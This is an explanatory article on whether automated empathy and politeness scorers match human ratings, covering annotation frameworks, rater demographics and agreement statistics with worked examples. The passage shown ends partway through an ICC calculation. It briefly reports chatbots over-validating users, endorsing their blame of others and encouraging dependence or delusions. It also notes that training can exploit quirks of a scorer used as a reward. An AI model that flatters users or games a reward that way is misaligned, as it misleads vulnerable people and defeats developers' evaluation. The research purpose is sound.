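# Whether automated scores for empathy and politeness match human judgements

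## What empathy and politeness scorers are

An empathy or politeness scorer is an automatic procedure that gives a text a number or label for how empathetic or polite it is. Some scorers count words and phrases such as "please" or "sorry". Others are statistical models that researchers have fitted to thousands of human ratings. The most recent are general language models, like those behind ChatGPT, that follow written instructions. Scorers are appealing because they can rate far more text than people can. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) paid people to rate about 11,000 requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, then used their scorer to rate about 400,000. Such scores are useful only if they match how people would have judged the same texts. Checking that requires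 some idea of what empathy and politeness look like in a text.

### Empathy as something in the text

In ordinary speech, "empathy" refers to something that happens inside a person. *Large Language Models and Empathy* (Sorin, Brin and colleagues), a review of twelve studies from 2023, describes a cognitive component (understanding what someone else feels) and an affective one (feeling something in response). Psychologists also treat empathy as a trait, a lasting disposition that is stronger in some people than in others. A scorer receives only words, so it has no access to the feeling or the trait.

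*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studies empathic communication rather than empathy as a trait. It defines empathic communication as acknowledging a person's emotions, experiences and point of view, and responding to them sensitively, so that the person feels understood. This definition lets a researcher score a chatbot's reply without first settling whether a chatbot can feel anything.

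The empathy that a reply expresses can differ from the empathy that its recipient perceives. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) measured expressed empathy in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, because asking people in distress to rate the replies they have just received is difficult and ethically risky, and because psychotherapy research links expressed empathy to good outcomes. The choice is reasonable, but it means that the ratings come from third parties reading the exchange.

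Sharma and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to develop EPITOME, a framework that divides expressed empathy into three mechanisms. Emotional reactions express warmth or concern. Interpretations show an understanding of what the other person is going through. Explorations are questions about feelings and experiences that the other person has not mentioned. Each can be absent, weak or strong. The examples below all answer a post by someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

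| Mechanism | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that only gives advice ("Try talking to friends") gets zero on all three, however useful the advice may be.

The mechanisms differ in how often and how strongly they appear in real conversations. Among 7,062 exchanges that the team annotated from TalkLife, a peer-support network, nearly half the replies contained some warmth, but only about 7% expressed it strongly. Fewer replies, roughly 22%, showed understanding, but those that did nearly always showed it in a strong, specific way. A single "empathy score" would hide this difference, and many datasets offer only one score.

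Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, measured how such blurring affects model performance. They collected 18 prediction tasks from nine existing English-language datasets. Some tasks have labels for specific empathic behaviours, others reduce empathy to a broad rating, and others cover only related matters, such as which emotion a text expresses. They trained a model on one task, adapted it to each of the other 17, and compared the result with a model that had skipped the first step. How finely the first task defined empathy, and how directly its labels matched that definition, predicted the gain or loss better than practical features such as the size of the dataset. Training first on tasks whose labels named specific components of empathy improved results more often and worsened them less often. The makers of one dataset, of condolences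 on the forum site Reddit, started from a theory with six dimensions but had annotators combine all six into one rating, so the labels lost the theory's detail.

### Politeness and face

Linguists disagree about what politeness is. *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, by Dimitrova-Galaczi, finds that researchers have equated it with formality, deference, indirectness, etiquette and tact, among other things. It attributes much of the confusion to a failure to separate the everyday notion (good manners) from the theoretical construct. Politeness scorers can also mix the two. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues asked raters how polite requests seemed to them, which is the everyday notion, but took their scorer's features from theory.

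The theory comes from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which presents a model they regarded as universal, based on a close study of English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Its central idea is face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the public self-image that everyone wants to maintain. Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Much ordinary talk puts one or the other at risk. A request imposes on the listener's freedom, a criticism withholds approval, and an apology lowers the speaker's standing. On this account, politeness is what people do to limit the damage to face.

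Brown and Levinson sort that work into a few strategies. The University of Southampton's *Social interaction and face*, a page of teaching exercises, gives an example of each, spoken by someone at a bus stop who has just found they have no money.

- **Bald on-record:** "Give me some money!" The speaker makes the request openly and does nothing to soften it.
- **Positive politeness:** "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow." The request is still open, but it comes with a claim of friendship, which attends to the listener's positive face.
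- **Negative politeness:** "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could I possibly borrow some money until tomorrow?" The apology and the hedging acknowledge the imposition and make it easier to refuse.
- **Off-record:** "Oh no, I'm out of cash, I forgot to go to the bank today." The speaker only hints, and can later deny having asked for anything.

The speaker can also walk home and ask nobody.

Positive and negative politeness are poor substitutes for each other. A friend who shows you a poem may want to hear what you loved in it, and careful hedging can come across as cold. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had people and three language models from 2024 write feedback on the same performances. The models relied on negative politeness even in situations where people preferred to build rapport, but readers still chose the models' feedback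 over the human feedback in 66% of comparisons. A scorer that rates politeness on a single scale would not capture this difference in strategy.

Politeness and empathy overlap only partly. In Brown and Levinson's scheme, advice threatens the listener's negative face, the wish not to be imposed on, so a considerate speaker softens it with wording such as "You could perhaps try talking to friends, if you feel up to it." This is more polite than blunt advice but no more empathetic by the EPITOME definitions. "This must be terrifying" is strongly empathetic but contains no courtesy.

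### One reply, three kinds of scorer

Sharma and colleagues use the reply "That must be terrible! I'm here for you" to explain their annotation. Scorers fall into three families, which use different features of a reply like this one.

A marker-based scorer looks for listed words and constructions. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues drew up a list of 20 entries, including gratitude, apologies, hedges, greetings and direct questions. Their program analyses the grammar of each sentence before it searches, because position can reverse a marker's effect. Requests with "please" in the middle ("Could you please say more") averaged 0.49 on their politeness scale, where 0 is the average request, while those that opened with "Please" averaged −0.30. Requests that thanked someone had the highest average, 0.87.

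The supportive reply has few of the features such a program counts. It contains no thanks, no "please" and no hedge. It does have a sentence that begins with "I" (average 0.12) and the word "you" (0.05), and "terrible" is the sort of word that a list of negative vocabulary contains (−0.13). These figures are averages over whole requests and were never meant to be summed, but a crude tool that summed them would give the reply 0.04, close to zero. It would also lower the score for "terrible", the one word that shows understanding. The list was made for requests, so this test is unfair to it, but the result shows the risk of using an off-the-shelf politeness tool on support conversations.

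A trained classifier learns from human-labelled examples, rather than a list, to predict the labels of new texts. For EPITOME, Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowdworkers by phone and with practice posts, collected labels for 10,143 pairs of post and reply, and fitted a classifier to those labels. One part of the model turns the post into numbers, a second part does the same for the reply, and a further step combines the two, so the same reply can get a different label under a different post. The model outputs a level from 0 to 2 for each mechanism, along with the words in the reply that support that level.

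The human label for "That must be terrible" is a strong interpretation, and a good classifier should reproduce it. By the framework's definitions, "I'm here for you" would count as a weak emotional reaction, since it implies concern without naming a feeling. Exploration would score 0 because the reply contains no question. These scores are much closer to how a person would take the reply. But they are based entirely on labels that eight trained people gave to material from two platforms, and may match human judgement less well on other material.

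These two families overlap. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, for example, also fed their 20 markers and plain word counts into a classifier fitted to human ratings.

A language-model judge is a general model that receives the conversation, a written rubric and often a few worked examples, and returns a rating. It doesn't need training on thousands of labelled texts, and a developer can change what it measures by rewriting the rubric. Kumar and colleagues gave three such models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 21 questions from four frameworks. One question from EPITOME is whether the response tries to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings, and for our reply the answer should be no. Under Lend an Ear, our reply would probably score fairly well on how far the supporter validated their partner's emotions, but poorly on how far the supporter used paraphrase to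 show understanding. Under a third framework, Perceived Empathy, the judge must estimate how far the reply would make the other person feel cared for, which means guessing a stranger's reaction. The rating therefore depends heavily on the rubric, and a score of 4 out of 5 for empathy means little to someone who hasn't read the question.

### What people use the scores for

One use of scorers is in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases on which researchers compare systems. Lahnala and colleagues note that evaluations of language models increasingly include empathy and emotional support. Early work used little automatic scoring. Most of the 2023 studies that Sorin and colleagues reviewed relied on human judgement, which in one case was only the authors' own impression. The automatic measures included ROUGE and BLEU, which count how many words a reply shares with a reference reply.

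Scorers can also monitor systems already in use. Kumar and colleagues argue for evaluation before and during deployment, and point to companion chatbots that have encouraged delusions, emotional dependence and suicide. Matthew Groh, a co-author, adds in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) that a language-model judge could make such conversations more accountable while preserving users' privacy. Scorers can also rate conversations between people. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifier over 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife and found that peer supporters did not become more empathetic over time, which they took as a reason to offer training and feedback.

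Developers can also use the scores to train the systems themselves. They can filter training data, keeping only the example replies that score above some threshold. Or they can use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Here Goodhart's law applies, the observation that a measure tends to get worse once it becomes a target.

Different errors matter for each of these uses. A benchmark can still compare systems if its scorer is too generous, provided it is equally generous to all of them. A monitor meant to catch the rare callous reply to a suicidal user has to score that reply correctly, however accurate it is on average. When the score is used as a reward, training can exploit any quirk of the scorer. Groh warns of over-validation, as when a chatbot tells someone that they did everything right and had no part in what went wrong.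 A scorer may be correct to give such a reply top marks for warmth, but a developer who uses that score as a reward will get more replies like it.

### What it means for a scorer to match people

Studies of scorers mainly report correlation and chance-corrected agreement. Correlation measures whether texts that people rate higher also tend to get higher scores. Chance-corrected agreement measures how often two raters give the same rating, beyond the matches expected by chance. A scorer that always gives one point more than the human rating correlates perfectly with it but never matches it. Researchers also use these statistics to measure how closely human raters match one another. EPITOME's annotators averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

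No such figure settles whether a scorer "matches human judgement" in general, because that question is really three.

Whether a score matches human judgement depends first on whose judgement is used. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used only raters living in the United States and told them to imagine each request as an email from a co-worker. Kumar and colleagues compared communication experts with untrained crowdworkers, but the person who received the reply might disagree with both groups.

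The 2013 politeness ratings cover only two-sentence requests in which the second sentence ends in a question mark. A chatbot's answer to a grieving user is a very different kind of text.

Finally, whether a scorer is good enough depends on its use. One that can rank ten chatbots may still be unreliable for judging a single conversation, and even less suitable for training.

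## Deciding whose judgement the scorer should match

Three kinds of people can provide the human judgements, and they often disagree about the same text. The person who received the reply knows how it felt. Lay third parties, usually paid crowdworkers, read the exchange afterwards and are cheap enough to recruit by the hundred. Trained experts rate the exchange against definitions they have studied.

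### Who finds an email polite

Even among lay readers, it matters who does the rating. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, introduced POPQUORN, a dataset that records each rater's background. For the politeness ratings, they recruited 506 people from a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Each person rated 50 workplace emails from 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite), imagining that a colleague had sent them. Of the 3,718 emails, 1,372 came from the archive of the energy company Enron, and the rest were versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite. This gave 25,042 ratings, an average of nearly seven per email.

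Pei and Jurgens then estimated how a rater's background shifted the rating of the same email. Their statistical model gives every email its own baseline, so a group doesn't appear to rate higher just because it was given nicer emails. Black raters scored an email 0.19 points higher than Asian raters did, and White raters scored it 0.06 higher. People with a college or graduate degree scored it about 0.14 lower than people whose education ended with high school. Women scored it very slightly lower than men. The largest differences involved age. Every older group gave higher scores than the 18-to-25s, but the difference didn't rise steadily with age. It was 0.31 points for people aged 50 to 54 and only 0.08 for those aged 30 to 34.

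Deliberately rewriting the emails raised their average politeness rating from 2.8 to 3.6. The model's effects for age and education add up, so a 52-year-old who left education after high school would rate an email about 0.45 points higher than a 22-year-old college graduate, which is more than half the 0.8-point gain from rewriting. A scorer that one of them finds accurate will therefore seem too harsh or too generous to the other.

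The difference matters most when the absolute score counts, for instance if a company holds back every draft that scores below 3. It matters less for rankings, because shifting every email's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. The estimates are less certain than you might expect from 25,042 ratings. The model has no term for the individual rater, although one strict person contributes 50 ratings, so some of what looks like a group difference may come from a few people.

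### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Sociodemographic prompting, which means telling a language-model judge to answer as a member of a particular group, costs almost nothing compared with recruiting raters from every group. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested it on POPQUORN with nine older models, including GPT-4, in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*.

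With no identity in the prompt, all nine models predicted White raters' politeness scores better than those of Black or Asian raters. The average error was between 0.07 and 0.27 points larger for Black raters than for White ones. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because one person's rating is harder to predict than the average of several. Only 2,222 of the 3,718 emails had any rating from a Black participant, and many of those probably had just one.

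Adding the rater's identity did not reliably improve the predictions. For Black raters, it made them worse in five models and better in two, with no clear change in the other two. GPT-4's error grew by 0.13 points for Black raters and shrank by 0.11 for Asian raters.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (September 2026), Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini ran a stricter test on 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They compared the probabilities a model gave to each of the five points on the scale, rather than a single rating, with the distribution of the group's actual ratings. Across three tasks (politeness, offensiveness and intimacy), models with no identity in the prompt again came closest to White raters, and also to college-educated ones. Among models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, the order by race stayed the same when the team compared groups with equal numbers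 of raters, so having too little data for some groups doesn't fully explain the result.

On politeness, the models whose ratings changed most when they were told whom to imitate also gained the most accuracy, but the gain came more from correcting a general bias than from matching the groups. Without an identity, the models rated the emails at 0.38 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while people gave 0.58. Naming an identity tended to raise the models' ratings, which brought them closer to those of people in general. Only 5 of the 11 identities moved the models in the direction in which the group actually differs from the average. Asian raters, for example, were stricter than average, but models told to answer as an Asian person became more generous. On offensiveness, a similar rise in ratings reduced accuracy. Instruction-following models matched Black raters less closely when told to answer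 as a Black person than when given no identity.

If the error falls after a developer adds an identity, that may not mean the model has taken on that group's view. The developer can check by adding a different identity and seeing whether the error falls just as much. The largest model that Occhipinti and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models might do better. But among the models they tested, larger ones gained no more from an identity than smaller ones did. For now, a developer who wants to know how a group judges politeness has to ask people from that group.

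### Experts and lay readers on emotional support

Experts and lay readers disagree most about the empathy of replies that are pleasant to read but may do some harm. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from people venting and half from people asking for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

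Working with a clinical psychologist, the team defined nine behaviours that a reply might contain. A rater marks each as present or absent and rates the strength of those present from 1 to 4. The team used factor analysis, which finds behaviours that vary together, to sort the nine into three groups. Soothe covers comfort, such as calming the person down, affirming their worth or calling their feelings understandable. Reframe covers other ways of seeing the situation, including psychological explanation and gentle doubt about the person's moral verdict. Endorse covers agreement with the person's account of who is to blame and why, along with language that intensifies emotion.

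In the rubric's examples, "It makes sense that you'd feel frustrated" validates a feeling, while "They clearly don't respect you" endorses, because it states the writer's guess about someone else's motives as fact. The endorse group was almost unrelated to the other two, so a reader can't tell from a reply's warmth whether it endorses.

Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80% to 93% of the replies, and each endorsing behaviour in 19% to 40%. Giving GPT-5.6 the role of a friend or a therapist made it more soothing than it was with no role. As a friend, it also endorsed more (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed slightly less. As a therapist, it endorsed less (by 0.10) and reframed more (by 0.22).

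These figures come from two language-model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, and are only as reliable as those judges. Chi and colleagues therefore had two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme code 60 of the replies. They also recruited 94 American adults through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, to rate 90 replies, with about three people rating each. The table gives weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

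| Who is compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with the lay average | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the lay average | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Lay average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

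How well an automated judge appears to perform depends on whose ratings it is compared with. On Reframe, Claude Sonnet 5's agreement is 0.65 with the experts but 0.30 with the lay readers, using the same rubric and the same kind of reply. A developer who had only the lay figures might well have rejected the model as a judge.

Part of that drop is noise, because the lay raters barely agreed with one another. Their intraclass correlation, a reliability measure that equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29 for Soothe, 0.27 for Reframe and 0.08 for Endorse. No scorer can closely match an average that would change if three other people had answered. The experts also used the same rubric as the models, while the lay raters used a simplified one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task's wording.

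In the table, the models score above 0.6 on Endorse against the experts' average, while the two experts score only 0.40 against each other. This doesn't show that the models beat the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks and makes the average easier to agree with than either person. Chi and colleagues also warn against reading the table that way.

Their most striking result is that lay readers often overlook endorsement. The two experts agreed on 30 instances of an endorsing behaviour, and a majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of them (60%), compared with 86% for soothing behaviours. The lay raters missed this many even though the instances were clear enough for both experts to mark and the raters had been instructed to look for them. With only 30 instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Where both experts had found no endorsement,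 the lay raters were right in 86% of cases, so their errors lean towards missing it.

The difference did not show up in the overall ratings either. On a scale from 0 to 4, the lay raters gave the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist's 2.78 and those with no role 2.73. A developer who relied on such ratings would not see that the friend role leads the model to endorse more. Whether that is bad depends on the case, since someone who has really been wronged may need the endorsement. Chi and colleagues' experts established that the behaviour occurs, but the study did not measure its effect on anyone who read the replies.

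### What recipients report

Chi and colleagues' lay raters judged support meant for somebody else. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked the recipients. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with a chatbot about their own tasks and troubles. They then rated every reply on seven aspects of empathy, including understanding their feelings and remembering what they had said earlier. People probably still judge replies in the same way, although the quality of these replies is out of date because the chatbots ran on models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2).

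Conversations with at least one reply that the user rated poor scored 0.66 points lower overall on a five-point scale, after the team accounted for the model, the topic and the user's traits. The same person gave both ratings, so a bad mood could have lowered both. Still, a scorer that averages over replies may miss the one that spoiled the conversation for the user.

Some ratings depended on things only the participant could have known. One participant typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and got advice on adopting a child. The same person marked replies down for not offering videos, though they had never asked for any. The chatbot told another participant, who was heartbroken over suing a sister, that it couldn't help but a mental health professional might. "I get the recommendation, but that's not how you lead," the participant wrote. An outside rater using a safety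 checklist might have given that reply full marks.

Suh and colleagues also tested whether a scorer could reproduce the recipients' ratings. They gave GPT-4o the full conversations and the definitions of the seven aspects. It chose the right one of five levels 48.7% of the time. Always answering "very good" would have been right 47% of the time, because users rated about 90% of the conversations good or very good. The scorer came within one level in 96% of cases, but always answering "good" would have done so in 97%. Its ranking of the conversations partly agreed with the users' (a rank correlation of 0.37). A newer scorer might do better, but it still couldn't account for wishes that the user never typed.

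Lay readers' ratings may agree with recipients' ratings more closely than experts' ratings do. In a comparison by Kumar and colleagues, support-seekers' ratings of their own experience agreed better with crowdworkers' ratings (median weighted kappa of 0.33) than with experts' (0.11), though the support-seekers mostly used the top of the scale.

Research on emotion points to a similar gap between how speakers rate their own feelings and how observers rate them. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on observers' labels could predict speakers' own ratings. The models could not predict how calm or agitated the speakers felt. Their predictions of whether the feeling was pleasant were moderately good (about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match), and much better when the content mattered personally to the speaker (0.6 to 0.8).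 This is mildly encouraging for emotional support, where the content usually matters to the speaker, but a model that recognises a feeling may not be able to judge whether a reply responds to it well.

A developer who can't reach the recipients can try to choose third parties who resemble them, though the gain looks small. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators who shared an author's demographics typically identified 60% of the broad emotions the author had reported, compared with 56% for other annotators. *EMPA* (2026) describes a pilot of another approach, in which annotators study a card about a person's worries, traits and state of mind, then answer in character whether they would feel understood. This focuses raters on the right question, but it also asks them to do what the models in Occhipinti and colleagues' study did badly, and a rater who knows someone only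 from a card may fall back on a stereotype.

### Averaging the raters or keeping their disagreement

Suppose a developer has chosen lay readers and collected seven ratings for each email. The usual next step is to keep only the average rating.

One person's rating contains a lot of random variation, and averaging several people's ratings cancels some of it. When Pei and Jurgens had people rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, the raters agreed poorly with one another (0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement). Yet their average ratings correlated at 0.67 with scores that an earlier project had collected for the same comments. The averages had captured something stable that was hard to see in any single rating. Averaging is also practical, since a filter or a training reward usually needs one number per text.

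An average mostly reflects the largest group in the pool of raters. On those Reddit comments, the averages of White raters correlated at 0.66 with the earlier scores, and those of Black and Asian raters at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens suspect that the earlier scores largely record White raters' views. They argue that such disagreements in subjective tasks are valid differences, not mistakes. Smaller groups have noisier averages, which will account for some of the gap, but this doesn't change which group has the most influence on the overall average.

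Raters can also disagree in ways that an average doesn't show. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated a comment's offensiveness from 1 to 5. The men gave 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but only the women's group includes someone who found the comment very offensive. Similarly, an email averages 3 for politeness whether everyone rates it 3 or half the raters give it 1 and half give it 5, but in the second case it will insult half the people who receive it.

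Defenders of averaging can reply that raters also disagree because some were tired or misread the question. This is right about labels that record a defined behaviour, such as whether a chatbot has stated a stranger's motives as fact. A careful reader can usually check that in the text, so a rater who misses it has made a mistake. The reply is wrong about labels that record a reaction, such as how polite an email seems, because a reader can hardly be mistaken about having a reaction. Disagreement is therefore more worth preserving in labels of reactions than in labels of defined behaviours. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since two trained raters using the same rubric reached an agreement of only 0.40 on Endorse.

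Keeping the disagreement also takes more raters than most projects pay for. With seven ratings per email, a small group's spread of opinion may come from only two people. Occhipinti and colleagues combined at most two traits at a time, such as gender and race, because narrower groups had too few raters for stable results. They also cite work showing that a rater's past ratings predict the next one better than demographic labels do. A sensible compromise is to store every rating with an anonymous rater number and whatever background the person agreed to share, and average only at the end. The developer can then report the spread beside the average and check later whether one group or a few strict individuals account for the spread.

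### Matching the reference to the use

A workable rule is to take the reference from the people whose objection would show that the score was wrong.

If a company claims that its customers find its emails polite, the scorer should match the judgement of customers rather than linguists. The reference ratings should come from lay readers who resemble the customers in age, education and background, with enough readers in each group to report results separately. POPQUORN's ratings might be suitable if the customers are American office workers, but not if they are teenagers in Jakarta.

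If a developer claims that users feel understood, only users can say whether that is true. Users tend to rate generously, and each has their own standard for what is good, so it's better to have the same person rate several systems than to compare one person's 4 with another's 5. The developer should also collect enough bad conversations to test whether the scorer catches them. Users rated only 20 of Suh and colleagues' 672 conversations poor or very poor, which is too few for that test.

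Some claims are about what a reply does, for instance that a chatbot doesn't confirm people's suspicions about their partners. Users are unreliable judges of such claims because they may like a reply and not notice that it endorses their suspicions. Testing these claims requires trained raters and written definitions, with more than two raters for any behaviour on which experts still disagree as much as they did on Endorse.

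A score that will steer training needs to be compared with recipients' ratings and experts' ratings separately. If the developer combines the two into one number, a large gain in how supported people feel can hide a rise in endorsement.

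## Measuring agreement between scorer and people

After choosing the human reference, a developer has two sets of ratings for the same texts, one from people and one from the scorer. Several statistics summarise how well the two sets match, and the same scorer can do well on one statistic and badly on another. Suppose people rate five replies for empathy from 1 to 5, and a scorer rates the same replies.

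| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Scorer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 |

The scorer rates every reply one point higher than people do, except E, which people already gave the maximum score. Depending on the statistic, its agreement with people is either excellent or slightly worse than chance.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Result |
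|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | Do the two sets of ratings rise and fall together along a straight line? | 0.94 |
| Spearman's ρ | Do they put the replies in the same order? | 0.97 |
| Pairwise agreement | When people prefer one of two replies, does the scorer prefer it too? | 8 of 9 |
| Leniency | How much higher does the scorer rate, on average? | +0.8 |
| Cohen's kappa | How often do the ratings match exactly, beyond chance? | −0.05 |
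| Quadratically weighted kappa | How close are the ratings, beyond chance, if large misses count most? | 0.64 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How close are the ratings of any number of raters, beyond chance? | 0.63 |
| ICC, consistency | Do the ratings agree apart from a constant difference in level? | 0.90 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Do they agree in level as well? | 0.69 |

### Agreement on order

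Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line when you plot the scorer's ratings against people's. If x stands for people's ratings, y for the scorer's, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

People's ratings differ from their average by −1.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6. The scorer's differ from its own average by −1.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The products of the paired differences add up to 3.6. The squared differences add up to 5.2 for people and 2.8 for the scorer, so r = 3.6 / √(5.2 × 2.8) = 0.94. Because the calculation subtracts each average first, r stays the same if the scorer adds a constant extra point to every rating.

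Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks instead of ratings. Tied replies each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so people's ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 and 5, and the scorer's are 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5. This gives ρ = 9 / √(9.5 × 9) = 0.97. Using ranks makes sense if you doubt that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. But short scales produce many ties. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, point out that when someone rates 100 texts from 1 to 5, at least 20 must get the same rating, and that researchers dispute how well rank correlations handle ties.

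Pairwise agreement is the easiest to explain to someone outside the field:

pairwise agreement = pairs on which scorer and people prefer the same reply / pairs on which people have a preference

Five replies make ten pairs. People rate B and C equally, which leaves nine pairs to compare. The scorer ranks the same reply higher as people do in eight of these and ties D with E, so the result is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Some researchers give half credit when only the scorer ties, which would raise the result to 0.94, so anyone publishing a figure needs to give the rule for ties as well.

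### Agreement on level

Leniency is the scorer's rating (y) minus people's rating (x), averaged over all n replies: Σ(y − x) / n. Here it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a scorer that rates half the replies two points too high and the other half two points too low has a leniency of zero.

Cohen's kappa compares the share of exact matches (p₀) with the share that chance would produce (pₑ):

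κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Only reply E matches, so p₀ is 0.2. pₑ is the agreement we would expect if people and the scorer each kept their own mix of ratings but assigned them at random. People give a 3 to 40% of replies and the scorer to 20%, so both would give a 3 to the same reply 8% of the time. The figure is also 8% for a 4 and for a 5, which makes pₑ 0.24 and kappa (0.2 − 0.24) / 0.76 = −0.05. Kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a complete miss, just like a 1 against a 5. This makes it a poor fit for ratings, though it suits labels with no order, such as which emotion a text expresses.

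Quadratically weighted kappa gives credit for near misses:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference on the same reply) / (average squared difference if ratings were paired at random)

Four replies are off by one point and one is exact, so the numerator, the average squared difference, is 0.8. Pairing each of the five human ratings with each of the five scorer ratings gives 25 squared differences with an average of 2.24. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.8/2.24 = 0.64. Squaring makes a two-point miss count four times as much as a one-point miss. Other versions use linear weights, which penalize large misses less, so "weighted kappa" is ambiguous unless the researcher names the weights.

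Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic but works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some texts:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha estimates chance disagreement by pooling all the ratings, whoever gave them. The ten ratings in the example form 45 pairs with an average squared difference of 2.13, so alpha is 1 − 0.8/2.13 = 0.63. An ordinal version, which measures the distance between two ratings by how many of the pooled ratings lie between them, gives 0.64. How a measure treats near misses can make a large difference in practice. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated a university chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. They often split between 1 and 2, which unweighted kappa counts as full disagreement, so it came out lower than their ordinal alpha of 0.69.

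Alpha is better suited to measuring agreement among people than between people and a scorer. Elangovan and colleagues note that Krippendorff intended it for interchangeable raters, whereas a scorer has to match the people. Chance correction also assumes that errors are roughly random. A scorer's errors are often systematic, like the extra point in the example, which can't be seen from a single alpha value.

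All chance-corrected measures need care when one label is rare. Suppose people flag 5 replies out of 100 as callous, and a scorer used as a monitor also flags 5, but only 2 replies are flagged by both. They agree on 94 replies, yet kappa is only 0.37. A scorer that never flags anything would agree with people on 95 and have a kappa of 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats such low kappa values as a possible artefact and reports raw agreement as well. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests judges on replies to users with psychosis, prefers kappa because it copes with imbalance. For a monitor, kappa is a fairer summary than raw agreement because the rare label is the one that matters. The most useful figure, though, is the share of callous replies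 the scorer missed, which here is 3 out of 5.

### The two intraclass correlations

An intraclass correlation divides the variation in a table of ratings into differences between replies, differences between the raters' averages, and whatever is left over. For n replies and k raters, with a mean square (squared variation divided by its degrees of freedom) for replies (MSR), for raters (MSC) and for the remainder (MSE), the two versions are

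consistency = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

absolute agreement = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) / n)

In the example, n is 5 and k is 2.

- **Replies:** the two ratings of each reply average 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5. The squared distances from the overall average of 3.8 add up to 3.8. Multiplying by the two raters and dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives an MSR of 1.9.
- **Raters:** the averages of 3.4 and 4.2 each lie 0.4 from 3.8, so the squares add up to 0.32. Multiplying by the five replies and dividing by k − 1 = 1 gives an MSC of 1.6.
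- **Remainder:** total squared variation is 9.6, of which replies account for 7.6 and raters for 1.6. Dividing the remaining 0.4 by (n − 1)(k − 1) = 4 gives an MSE of 0.1.

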